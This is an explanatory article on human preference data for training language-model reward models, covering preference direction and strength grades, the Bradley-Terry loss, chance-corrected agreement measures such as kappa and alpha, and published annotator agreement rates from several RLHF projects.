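# Agreement between annotators on preference direction and preference strength in language model feedback data

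## What do annotators record when they compare two responses?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their output. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as an exact rule, such as how helpful an answer is or how well a summary conveys the original. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between responses and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its responses highly.

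In its simplest form, an entry in preference data holds a prompt, two responses, and the choice of an annotator, a person who has read both responses. The choice gives the preference direction, either A over B or B over A. Many projects also ask annotators how much better the chosen response is, and the answer, for example "slightly better", is the strength grade. Developers favour comparisons because, as Lambert argues, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

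Projects differ in where the pairs come from. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) gave annotators Reddit posts and pairs of summaries. Before seeing the post or comparing the summaries, the annotators wrote down what they took each summary to mean. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with a model. At each turn, the crowdworker saw two possible replies and picked one to continue with. Some crowdworkers were asked to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, so in that part of the data the chosen reply is the worse one.

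In *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta's annotators wrote their own prompt and then chose between two responses, which came from different variants of the model to make them more varied. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), NVIDIA's annotators received a ready-made prompt. They rated each response separately on several qualities, including helpfulness and correctness, then compared the two and wrote a justification.

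The number of annotators per pair also varies, which limits what researchers can later learn about agreement. Wang and colleagues asked for three to five annotators per pair. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one judgement per pair to cover more pairs, but took 10 to 20% of each annotator's questions from a shared pool to compare annotators with one another.

### From a choice to a score

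A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its reading of a prompt and a response into one number, the score. Annotators never supply such a number. Developers infer it from the choices with the help of the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

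Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability.

Training looks for scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. For one comparison, with $r_c$ the score of the chosen response and $r_r$ that of the rejected one, the ordinary ranking loss is

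$$L = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

and training changes the reward model so as to lower the average of this quantity over the dataset.

Suppose a reward model gives response A a score of 2 and response B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is about 73%. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards each other and eventually past each other. Widening the gap in A's favour to 3 would raise the predicted chance to 95% and cut the loss for a choice of A to 0.05.

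This formula doesn't use the strength grade, so an annotator who found A barely better contributes the same term as one who found it vastly better. Score differences still come out larger for some pairs because annotators agree more about them. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer A, the loss over all 100 is lowest when the scores differ by about 1; if 95 do, the best difference is about 2.9. With only one judgement per pair, however, the reward model has no such tally to fit. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model must then learn strength entirely by generalising from one comparison to another. Strength grades could supply that information directly.

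### Four ways of recording strength

The four projects gave their annotators different scales and made different use of the answers.

| Project | What annotators could record | Tie allowed? | What the researchers did with the grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Nine points, for confidence that one summary is better than the other | Yes | Trained on direction only |
| Bai and colleagues | Eight points, four on each side | No | Dropped the weakest grade and gave all other comparisons equal weight |
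| Touvron and colleagues | A choice, plus "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure" | No | Turned the grades into margins |
| Wang and colleagues | Six grades from -3 to 3 with no 0, plus "Neither response is valid" | No | Averaged them across annotators and compared losses with and without them |

On the signed scale from -3 to 3, the sign gives the direction of the preference and the size gives its strength. The strength grade sets the margin, a number that the training loss subtracts from the difference between the two responses' scores, so a "significantly better" response has to outscore the other by more.

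A scale with an odd number of points has a midpoint for annotators who see no difference between the responses. Wang and colleagues used an even number to discourage noncommittal ratings and make annotators look harder at small differences. Their annotators could still reject a pair, but only when both responses were so bad that picking a winner was pointless. Scales with a midpoint are still in use. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which is about how assistants use what they remember about a user, participants chose among five options, including "about the same".

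Annotators who are forced to choose between two responses still tend to record ties, but in another form. Anthropic's instructions told crowdworkers to press a button near the middle, the small A or the small B, if they found two replies equally good or equally bad. Bai and colleagues then kept only comparisons with a preference stronger than the weakest grade. The instructions made the weakest grade close to a tie option, and the filter removed those ties from the data before training.

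NVIDIA's annotators had to prefer one response, but ties still appear in the data in several ways. The guidelines told annotators to prefer the shorter response if the two were equal in every other respect, so some of the "slightly better" grades reflect a tie-breaking rule about length. Some annotators wrote in their justifications that the responses were equal. Averaging also produced grades of 0, which no individual annotator could select. Wang and colleagues took the three most similar grades for each pair and rounded their mean, so grades of -1, -1 and 1 average to -0.33 and become 0. They excluded the 22% of pairs that ended at 0, and another 10% for which even the three closest grades were more than two points apart. The 7,118 published pairs are therefore ones on which annotators more or less agreed.

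Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI had already tested whether weak preferences are worth keeping by training reward models with and without them. They report that less confident judgements were less useful than confident ones but still better to include than to omit. This does not quite contradict Anthropic's decision to discard weak preferences. A hesitant judgement about two summaries may contain some information about which is better, whereas Anthropic's weakest grade also included pairs that crowdworkers had deliberately marked as equal.

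OpenAI's team used the confidence values to filter the validation set with which they selected reward models, but not in the training loss. For each annotator, they calculated the confidence value above which they expected that person's choices to match the team's 80% of the time, and kept only the judgements above it. The need for separate thresholds suggests that a given point on the scale did not mean the same thing to every annotator.

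### What a grade can mean

The most natural reading of a strength grade is the size of the gap in quality between the two responses. Kaufmann and colleagues define preference strength this way, as the difference between the utilities of two options, where utility is a number for how good an option is to the person choosing. In their example, someone chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. Both choices are clear, but an observer can't tell from them which preference is stronger.

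A grade can also express confidence, which is what OpenAI's annotators recorded. A large gap in quality often goes with high confidence, but either can occur without the other. If two replies are identical except that one contains a misspelt word, an annotator can be certain that the clean copy is only slightly better. When two replies recommend different doses of a medicine, the gap may be large because one is dangerously wrong, but an annotator without medical training may not know which.

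The third possibility is the importance of the difference, by some standard of what matters in a response. NVIDIA's guidelines rank following instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. "Much better" applies if only one answer is correct or only one follows all the instructions. "Slightly better" covers minor differences and matters of personal taste, provided the responses do not differ in correctness or in following instructions. In one example from the guidelines, reproduced by Wang and colleagues, the items in a list should have lower-case letters. One response used capitals and also got some facts wrong, and the model answer grades the other as "much better". Under these rules, an annotator who strongly dislikes a reply, but only for its tone, should still record a 1. The rules probably make grades more uniform, but the grades then measure how well a difference fits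 a category more than how strongly anyone feels about it.

Llama 2's lowest grade, "negligibly better / unsure", combines the size of the quality gap and the annotator's confidence in a single option. Annotators will choose it both when two responses are nearly identical and when they can't judge between very different answers, such as two different doses of a medicine. The data don't distinguish these cases. A small margin is appropriate for near-identical responses, but for the doses it is right only as an expression of doubt, since the real difference in quality may be as large as in any "significantly better" pair.

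The Bradley-Terry model has a similar merger built in, because its score difference restates how often people choose one response over the other. Bai and colleagues read their scores as predictions of the probability that people will prefer a response. They checked these predictions against held-out choices and found them very accurate for models trained on helpfulness data alone. In the example of the misspelt word, if 95 of 100 people pick the clean copy, the fitted score difference is about 2.9. A far better but more controversial answer that wins by 73 to 27 gets a difference of about 1. Annotators who grade by the size of the gap would put these two pairs in the opposite order, even if they are all careful and consistent, because the score measures unanimity instead.

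Coding the grades as 1, 2 and 3 also assumes that the step from "slightly better" to "better" equals the step from "better" to "much better", which no annotator has said. For this reason, *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which includes an audit of a later NVIDIA dataset with the same six grades, distinguishes whether grades help predict another annotator's choice, whether they correspond to correct probabilities, and whether they are equally spaced. Evidence that grades have predictive value is not evidence for either of the other two properties.

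### Direction and strength as separate questions

Two annotators' scores on the signed scale can differ by two points whether or not they prefer the same response. If they give a pair a 3 and a 1, they prefer the same response but disagree about how much better it is. If they give it a 1 and a -1, they prefer opposite responses, though both think the difference is slight. Counting only matching choices gives full agreement in the first case and full disagreement in the second. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* follows that convention when the same person judges a pair twice, and counts the judgments as consistent if the person prefers the same response in both sessions, regardless of strength.

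High agreement on direction implies little about agreement on strength. Two annotators can choose the same response every time, even if one marks every clear win as "much better" and the other uses that label only when the rejected response is terrible. Kaufmann and colleagues note that explicit grades of preference strength take extra effort to collect and that people have trouble grading their own preferences.

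Whether annotators need to agree on preference strength as well as direction depends on the training loss. The ordinary ranking loss uses only the direction, so it doesn't matter if annotators use the grades differently. If a developer turns the grades into margins, annotators also need to mean roughly the same thing by "much better".

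## How is agreement measured, and what does a given rate mean?

Percent agreement is the share of comparisons on which two annotators choose the same response. If three annotators judge a comparison and two prefer response A while one prefers B, one of the three pairs of annotators agrees, so the comparison counts as one third. The average over all comparisons estimates how often two randomly chosen annotators give the same answer.

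The percentage of items on which annotators agree is easy to understand but hard to compare across datasets, because some agreement arises by chance. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, point out that chance agreement is higher when there are fewer options. Two people who answer at random agree half the time with two options and a third of the time with three. Chance agreement is also higher when one answer is much more common than the rest. If two people each put 95% of items in one category and 5% in another at random, they will agree on 90.5% of items on average, so an observed rate of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

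Preference direction is rarely very lopsided, because the order of the responses is usually arbitrary. In NVIDIA's data, Wang and colleagues found that the averaged preference favoured the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Among tasks that did not average to zero, chance agreement on direction is 50.2%. Strength grades are less balanced, since strong preferences are rarer than weak ones.

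### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that two annotators actually achieve:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

Here $A_o$ is the observed agreement and $A_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level and negative for anything worse. In this invented example, two annotators compare the same 100 pairs of responses:

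| | Second annotator chose A | Second annotator chose B |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator chose A | 42 | 10 |
| First annotator chose B | 15 | 33 |

The two annotators agree on 42 + 33 = 75 of the 100 pairs, so $A_o$ is 0.75. The first annotator chose A 52 times and the second 57 times. If their choices were independent, both would choose A on 0.52 × 0.57 of the pairs and both would choose B on 0.48 × 0.43, which makes $A_e$ about 0.503. Kappa is (0.75 - 0.503) / (1 - 0.503), or about 0.50. When each annotator chooses A and B equally often, kappa equals $2A_o - 1$.

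Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between two labels drawn at random from all the annotators' labels. In the example, $D_o$ is 0.25 and $D_e$ is 0.498, so alpha is also about 0.50. For kappa, chance agreement is calculated from each annotator's own habits, such as a tendency to choose the first response, while for alpha it is calculated from all the labels pooled together. Alpha also works with any number of annotators and with missing judgements, so it suits a dataset like NVIDIA's, which has three to five annotators per pair.

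Artstein and Poesio recommend pooled statistics when researchers measure agreement on a small shared sample, as OpenAI's summarisation project did, and want to know how reliable the rest of the dataset is. The annotators in the sample then represent whoever labelled the rest, so the estimate of chance agreement shouldn't depend on their individual habits. In practice, the choice between kappa and alpha makes little difference.

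Deciding what value is good enough is harder, and Artstein and Poesio call the choice of threshold "little more than a black art". By a convention common in medicine, a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6 is "moderate". Content analysts, who classify texts for social research, traditionally want at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.8. A kappa of 0.50 is therefore respectable by the medical convention but too low for content analysts.

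An agreement threshold would be a poor guide to whether a model can learn from the data. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which models learned well from very noisy labels, provided the disagreements had no pattern. When the disagreements did have a pattern, the models learned it, which caused problems even when agreement was high. A few annotators who always favour longer answers could therefore damage a reward model more than a larger number who occasionally press the wrong button.

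### What happens to ties

A tie option raises the number of possible answers from two to three, and researchers must decide whether to count the ties. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports agreement both ways. In its MT-Bench study, which used a set of 80 two-turn questions for testing chatbots, 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared answers from six models. On the first turn, two people gave the same verdict 63% of the time with ties included and 81% with ties excluded. On the second turn, the figures were 67% and 82%.

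Part of the gap comes from chance agreement, which the study puts at 33% with ties and 50% without. Correcting for chance changes the first-turn figures to 0.45 and 0.62, so most of the gap remains. The rest comes from excluding comparisons that at least one person found too close to call, which cut the first-turn sample by a third, from 721 to 479. The 81% rate therefore describes an easier set of comparisons than the 63% rate does.

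People also often disagree about what counts as a tie. The rates and sample sizes imply that when at least one of two people called a tie, both did only about a quarter of the time on the first turn and a little over a third on the second.

Many preference datasets don't let annotators call a tie, and we can use the same figures to estimate how this affects agreement. If everyone who called a tie had tossed a coin instead, two people would have agreed on half of the comparisons that involved a tie, and overall agreement would have been about 71% on both turns. So on the first turn, the same judgements can produce a rate of 63%, 71% or 81%, depending on how researchers handle ties.

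The 71% is probably a little low for a real forced choice, since people who see no clear winner may still lean one way. Tie-breaking instructions, such as NVIDIA's rule about length, can raise agreement further even when neither annotator thinks one response is better.

Even the 33% chance level is an approximation, because it assumes people use all three options equally often. If they call a tie 5% of the time and split the rest evenly, chance agreement is about 45%. Subtracting only 33% would make the annotators look more consistent than they are. Artstein and Poesio make the same objection to any correction that treats all categories as equally likely, since researchers could improve their result just by adding options nobody uses.

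### Why weighted kappa mixes direction with strength

In ordinary kappa, every disagreement costs the same, so on a signed scale from -3 to 3 a 2 against a 3 is as bad as a -3 against a 3. Weighted kappa gives each kind of disagreement its own cost:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of pairs to which the first annotator gave grade $i$ and the second gave grade $j$, $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, and $w_{ij}$ is the penalty for that combination of grades. Quadratic weights, the usual choice for ordered grades, set the penalty to the square of the distance between the two grades. Alpha can use the same penalties.

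Wang and colleagues chose quadratic weights because they penalise a disagreement between -3 and 3 much more heavily than one between -1 and 1. That seems reasonable, but it leaves open how a small reversal compares with a disagreement about strength alone. If distance means the numerical difference between grades, -1 against 1 and 1 against 3 both receive a penalty of 4 (2 squared), although only the first is a disagreement about direction.

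Software may calculate the distance differently. Wang and colleagues refer to *cohen_kappa_score*, a function in the machine learning library scikit-learn. According to its documentation, the function offers linear and quadratic weights and by default uses only labels that occur in the data. The source code, a copy of which is on GitVerse, calculates distance from the labels' positions in the list, not their numerical values. NVIDIA's scale has no 0, so -1 and 1 are neighbours. With quadratic weights and the default label list, a reversal from -1 to 1 has a penalty of 1, while a disagreement between 1 and 3 has a penalty of 4.

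In a small sample, annotators may never use 2. The default then treats 1 and 3 as neighbours too, and the penalty for that disagreement falls from 4 to 1. Researchers who want numerical distances can instead list all seven values from -3 to 3, including the unused 0.

In an invented example, Ruth and Omar grade 100 pairs of responses on NVIDIA's scale, and so do Ines and Paul. Each annotator gives the grade 1 to 20 pairs, the grade -1 to another 20, and each of the other four grades to 15. Ruth and Omar give identical grades on 80 pairs. On the other 20, they prefer different responses, with one recording -1 and the other 1. Ines and Paul also give identical grades on 80 pairs. On their other 20, they prefer the same response, but one finds it slightly better and the other much better.

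| Statistic | Ruth and Omar (differ on direction) | Ines and Paul (differ on strength) |
|---|---|---|
| Identical grades | 80% | 80% |
| Kappa, unweighted | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Weighted kappa, by numerical value | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Weighted kappa, by position | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Percent agreement on direction | 80% | 100% |
| Weighted kappa for strength, where direction matches | 1.00 | 0.42 |

Weighted kappa is the same for both teams when the distance between ratings is measured by their numerical values. When distance is measured by the ratings' positions on the scale, kappa is higher for Ruth and Omar, who prefer opposite responses on a fifth of the pairs, than for Ines and Paul, who never do. Ines and Paul reach a weighted kappa of at least 0.85 on the signed scale, but their agreement on strength alone is only 0.42. The largest disagreements on a signed scale are between strong preferences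 in opposite directions, so annotators who avoid such disagreements can score well even if they use the strength grades quite differently.

Counting positions has some merit. If "slightly better" is close to a tie, two annotators at -1 and 1 nearly agree, and the one who gives a 3 is the outlier. But Ines and Paul's disagreements don't affect the ordinary ranking loss, while Ruth and Omar's give it contradictory labels for 20 pairs.

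Researchers could avoid the problem by separately reporting agreement on direction, with a note on how they treated ties, and agreement on strength, on a scale from 1 to 3, among annotators who chose the same response.

The strength figure needs its own chance correction. If annotators call 80% of their preferences slight, 15% medium and 5% strong, they will match on strength 66.5% of the time by chance, so 70% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.10. The figure should also be reported with the number of comparisons it covers. It includes only those where annotators chose the same response, which they do more often when the difference is clear, so it leaves out many close comparisons.

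### What 72.6% agreement can mean

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the annotators who supplied the training data for OpenAI's InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Although this rate measures only agreement on direction, at least two very different sets of comparisons could produce it.

In one, every pair is equally hard. Each annotator picks the generally preferred response with the same probability $p$, and two annotators agree if both pick it or both pick the other:

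$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.726$$

The solution is $p$ ≈ 0.836, so on every pair about 84% of choices go one way and 16% the other.

In the other set, each pair is either obvious or impossible to judge. Annotators always agree on the obvious pairs and choose at random on the rest, where they agree half the time. If $u$ is the share of obvious pairs, then $u + (1-u)/2 = 0.726$, which gives $u = 0.452$. The annotators' choices on the other 54.8% of pairs contain no information. Chance-corrected agreement doesn't distinguish the two sets, because with balanced choices kappa is 0.452 in both.

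The difference matters for judging a reward model. Developers often test one by checking how often it predicts choices it did not see in training. It does best by always predicting the more popular response. If all pairs are equally hard, it will then be right 83.6% of the time. If 45.2% of pairs are obvious and annotators split evenly on the rest, it will be right on all of the obvious pairs and half of the others, or 72.6% overall.

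These two cases are the extremes. For a pair on which a share $m$ of annotators prefers the more popular response, the best possible accuracy is $m$ and the agreement is $m^2 + (1-m)^2$, which is never larger than $m$. Average accuracy can therefore always reach at least the agreement rate. It is highest when all pairs are equally hard, because agreement rises faster and faster as $m$ grows, so a mixture of easy and hard pairs produces more agreement than uniform pairs with the same average $m$. With $A$ for the agreement rate and $C$ for the ceiling on accuracy,

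$$A \le C \le \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

Real comparisons lie between the extremes. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, agreement between people and GPT-4 as a judge rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the quality gap between the two models being compared widened, so the pairs were not equally hard. If annotators were unanimous on 30% of pairs and split about 73 to 27 on the rest, they would again agree 72.6% of the time, and the ceiling would be about 81%.

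Ouyang and colleagues also report that their reward models predicted the choices of annotators in the training set with 72.4% accuracy, and those of annotators outside it with 69.6%. If the agreement rate and the accuracy come from similar comparisons, 72.4% could be close to the highest possible accuracy or 11 percentage points below it. Developers who treat the agreement rate as the highest possible accuracy would assume the models were close to it and might stop trying to improve them.

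A model can agree with people more often than they agree with one another. On the first turn of MT-Bench, with ties excluded, GPT-4 matched human choices 85% of the time, while two people matched 81% of the time. When people agree at that rate, the formula gives a ceiling between 81% and 89% for a model's agreement with them, so a judge that usually sides with the majority could reach 85%. The comparison somewhat favors GPT-4, because the researchers showed it each pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as ties. The 85% therefore excludes pairs on which its choice depended on the order.

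Narrowing down the ceiling requires at least four annotators per pair. With three annotators and no ties, either all of them agree or they split two to one, and the pairwise agreement rate already determines how often each happens. At a rate of 72.6%, all three agree on 58.9% of pairs, whether the pairs are equally hard or a mixture of obvious and hopeless ones. Four annotators, however, would split two to two on about 11% of pairs if all are equally hard and on about 21% if they are a mixture.

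Adding annotators is less helpful for finding out why people disagree. The 83.6% in the equally hard case could mean that each person wavers, choosing the less popular response about one time in six. It could equally mean that preferences are stable, with 83.6% of people always choosing one response and 16.4% always choosing the other. Two randomly chosen people from that second population would agree only 72.6% of the time, even though nobody made a mistake.

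Researchers have to show the same people the same pairs again to tell the two populations apart. People with stable preferences would repeat every choice, while those who waver would repeat only 72.6% of theirs. A reward model that gives each response a single score can't exceed 83.6% accuracy in either population. If preferences are stable, though, a model that also took the annotator's identity as input could in principle predict every choice.

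## How often do annotators agree on which response is better?

Two annotators comparing the same pair of responses typically prefer the same one 60% to 77% of the time. Random choices would match 50% of the time, so annotators share some idea of what makes a response better. Still, in a typical dataset, a second annotator would have chosen the other response in roughly three out of ten comparisons.

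Published agreement rates date back to 2019. The projects that reported them differed in whose judgments they compared, how similar the responses were and how they handled ties. These differences can change the rate by more than ten percentage points.

### How OpenAI's annotators caught up with its researchers

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) showed annotators four outputs at a time and asked them to pick the best. In one task, the outputs continued an excerpt from a book, and annotators looked for the most positive and happy continuation. In another, the outputs summarised a Reddit post. For 5% of the questions, five annotators each gave an answer, and two of the authors later answered 100 of these questions.

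Two annotators agreed on 38% of the continuations and 46% of the summaries, compared with 25% expected from random choices among four options. Two authors agreed more often, on 62% of the continuations and 61% of the summaries. An author and an annotator agreed on 44% and 38%. The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the rates between authors and annotators, but a table in the appendix gives them as the rates between two annotators. The table is probably right, since it lists every combination with a margin of error.

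Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the task. All four outputs came from the same model and were often similar. Each summary usually had some flaw, so an annotator had to decide whether, say, a missing point was worse than a clumsy sentence. Honest annotators weigh such flaws differently, which also made careless ones hard to detect. They suggest asking people to describe what is wrong with a summary instead. Two people who disagree about which problem is worst may still agree that both problems are real.

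The annotators may also have taken a shortcut. In a separate evaluation, they preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to a human-written summary 97% of the time. The researchers suspect that some annotators mainly checked whether a summary copied the original, because copied sentences are almost certain to be accurate. Annotators who share this shortcut will agree with one another without judging the qualities the researchers care about.

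In OpenAI's next summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues again used Reddit posts but managed their annotators much more closely. They had new annotators practise on a shared set of comparisons, and for some comparisons immediately told them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They kept people who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Annotators could discuss hard cases in a chat room or on video calls, and the researchers dismissed the weakest performers.

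In the resulting training data, two annotators chose the same summary 72% of the time. Chance agreement was 50%, because each comparison had only two summaries and the researchers left out comparisons on which someone was indifferent. Correcting for chance allows a rough comparison with the 2019 results. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between annotators judging Reddit summaries rose from 0.28 to 0.44, while agreement between researchers barely changed, from 0.48 to 0.46.

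Training and selection therefore seem to have brought the annotators up to the researchers' level, but not beyond it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the models had changed as well, and picking the best of four summaries is a different task from choosing between two.

The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time on pairs of summaries written by a single model. On the same kind of pair, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time. The margins of error, 4 and 2 percentage points respectively, are wide enough to explain this unexpected gap.

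### Difficulty, discussion and extra opinions

In the same project, agreement between annotators and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient annotators on the easiest. This range therefore reflects both annotator skill and the difficulty of the comparison.

Agreement among the researchers gives a cleaner estimate of the effect of difficulty. They agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries were random samples from one model trained by reinforcement learning, and about 80% of the time when a model wrote one summary and a person wrote the other. Difficulty alone can apparently change the agreement rate by 15 percentage points, even among people who designed the task.

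When the researchers discussed comparisons with each other, they agreed about 95% of the time. Discussion can reveal a factual error that one person missed, settle what the instructions mean, or lead someone to defer to a more confident colleague. The 95% figure therefore shows that the researchers could usually reach a common answer, but it is weak evidence of how often two people would agree independently.

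Taking the majority choice of three annotators also raised agreement with researchers, from 72% to 77% on the comparisons that enough people had judged. The size of this increase is evidence about the kind of disagreement involved. Suppose the researchers choose in the same way as the annotators. If every pair is equally hard and two individuals agree 72% of the time, a majority of three should agree with a researcher about 78% of the time. If instead some pairs are obvious and choices on the rest are random, agreement should stay at 72%.

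The observed 77% is much closer to the first prediction, so many of the contested pairs probably had a more popular choice that a single annotator sometimes missed. By contrast, Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out the annotators with poorer agreement did not improve the reward model.

OpenAI's InstructGPT project extended the method from summaries to the requests that customers sent to the company's models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly for their agreement with researchers on a test. These annotators agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. A second group from the same suppliers, who had not taken the test, agreed 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time.

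The selected annotators agreed less often than the second group, but selection may not be the reason. The second group produced none of the training data, so the two groups probably judged different comparisons, and the second group's may have been easier.

InstructGPT's agreement rate also depends on how its comparisons were collected. Annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the researchers turned each ranking into pairs. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs, only eight of which are between neighbours. The others include the best response against the worst, which is presumably an easy choice. A project that shows people only two responses from the same model doesn't get easy pairs this way.

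### Anthropic's crowdworkers and the missing figure for Llama 2

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic instead chose crowdworkers by spot-checking their writing and did not filter them on agreement. They guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge its replies well. They largely let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that a large and varied dataset would make up for less checking.

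Anthropic's researchers later judged about 320 comparisons from the test set and agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The dataset already excluded the weakest preferences, so near-ties can't explain the low rate. The researchers suspected the sample was unusually hard, because their reward model was also several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

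Crowdworkers had also written the conversations and knew what they wanted from them, while researchers read them afterwards. Differences in fact-checking may have added to the disagreement. Bai and colleagues did not expect crowdworkers to check facts much, and note that they often preferred replies with links that didn't work.

The largest reward model that Anthropic trained to predict the crowdworkers' choices agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. A model trained on many people's choices tends to learn what they have in common, which cancels out some individual mistakes, as a majority vote of three annotators does. Anthropic had also trained the model on other preference data before the crowdworkers' data, which may have helped.

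Anthropic did not report how often two crowdworkers agreed, so its 63% is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 72%. Meta's Llama 2 paper gives no agreement rate on direction for its preference data. Llama 2's training loss used strength grades as margins, but outsiders can't tell how often a second annotator would have reversed a comparison that received a large margin.

### Asking about helpfulness and safety separately

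Annotators who choose the better response overall sometimes have to weigh one quality against another. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer follows the request, but a refusal is safer. Two annotators can agree on both points and still choose different responses.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had crowdworkers rank responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, so the crowdworkers didn't have to trade one off against the other. For comparison, the researchers also had responses from the same first round of the project labelled with a single overall preference. Agreement was 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety, compared with 61.7% for the overall preference.

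Asking about helpfulness and safety separately raises agreement substantially. Corrected for a chance level of 50%, it rises from 0.23 to 0.38 for helpfulness and 0.33 for safety. However, Dai and colleagues do not report margins of error or say how they treated ties. Separate questions also do not settle how much helpfulness to give up for safety. In this project, the researchers decided that when they set a limit on harm during training.

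The project's research team also inspected at least 10% of each batch of labels and accepted the batch only if it agreed with at least 90% of the labels it checked. Two annotators who each matched the same reference answers 90% of the time would agree with each other at least 80% of the time, well above 69%, so the inspection must have measured something else. It may have included easier labels, such as whether a response was safe at all, or the inspectors may have approved any choice they found defensible. A high approval rate is therefore weak evidence that a second annotator would have made the same choice independently.

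In Dai and colleagues' data, annotators agreed slightly less about safety than about helpfulness. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found the reverse in *RMB*, a benchmark for reward models, with 70% agreement on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness. GPT-4 produced RMB's preference labels. To check them, three students compared a sample of 200 pairs, partly from RMB and partly from an older benchmark, and could not choose a tie.

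Before choosing, the students read lists of features that a good answer to the prompt should have, and picked the five they thought most important. Such lists probably raise agreement, but the students used them for both questions, so they don't explain the 16-point gap.

The responses are a likelier explanation for the difference in agreement. RMB took its responses from 14 models of very different strength, so annotators often compared a harmful answer with a careful refusal. In the first round of Safe RLHF, a single small model generated the responses, and both responses in a pair could be safe or both unsafe. Deciding which of two unsafe answers is worse is harder than telling an unsafe answer from a refusal.

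A narrower criterion does not always lead to more agreement. In a 2019 OpenAI study, annotators had a narrower question for book excerpts, where they only had to pick the happiest continuation, than for summaries. They agreed with each other 38% of the time on the book excerpts and 46% on the summaries, while the researchers agreed equally often on both tasks.

### Tasks and topics that divide people

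Judgements depend more on personal taste for some requests than for others. *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) collected four judgements on each of 1,752 pairs of responses across 11 kinds of task. The annotators were 16 native English speakers with university degrees who had each judged at least nine out of ten easy pairs correctly in a test. They could call a tie and did so 4.9% of the time.

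The researchers compared each annotator's answer with the most common answer among the other three. The two matched 67.0% of the time overall. Agreement was highest for reasoning over numerical data, at 74.3%, and for extracting information from a text, at 73.8%. It was 63.4% for summaries, 62.6% for brainstorming and 59.5% for open questions, which come without a source text.

Lyu and colleagues attribute the pattern to how easily people can verify an answer. An extracted date is right or wrong, whereas two lists of ideas may differ in content, detail and tone, and people weigh these differently. The result for open questions fits this explanation less well because the category includes factual questions, such as whether tomatoes contain MSG.

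Length may be part of the reason. On open questions, always picking the shorter response matched the annotators' most common answer 61.6% of the time, slightly more often than a fourth annotator did. When both responses give the correct fact, people may be choosing mainly between a brief answer and a fuller one, and their tastes differ.

Experts show a similar pattern when they compare much longer texts. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes 5,651 comparisons between *DeepResearch* reports, which are long answers that an AI system writes after searching for sources. Three experts from a pool of 16 judged each pair. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs.

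Agreement between experts varied by topic. The chance-corrected rate was 0.50 for law and regulation, 0.48 for science and technology, 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts. If choices were balanced between the two responses, these rates correspond to about 75%, 74%, 69% and 67% agreement.

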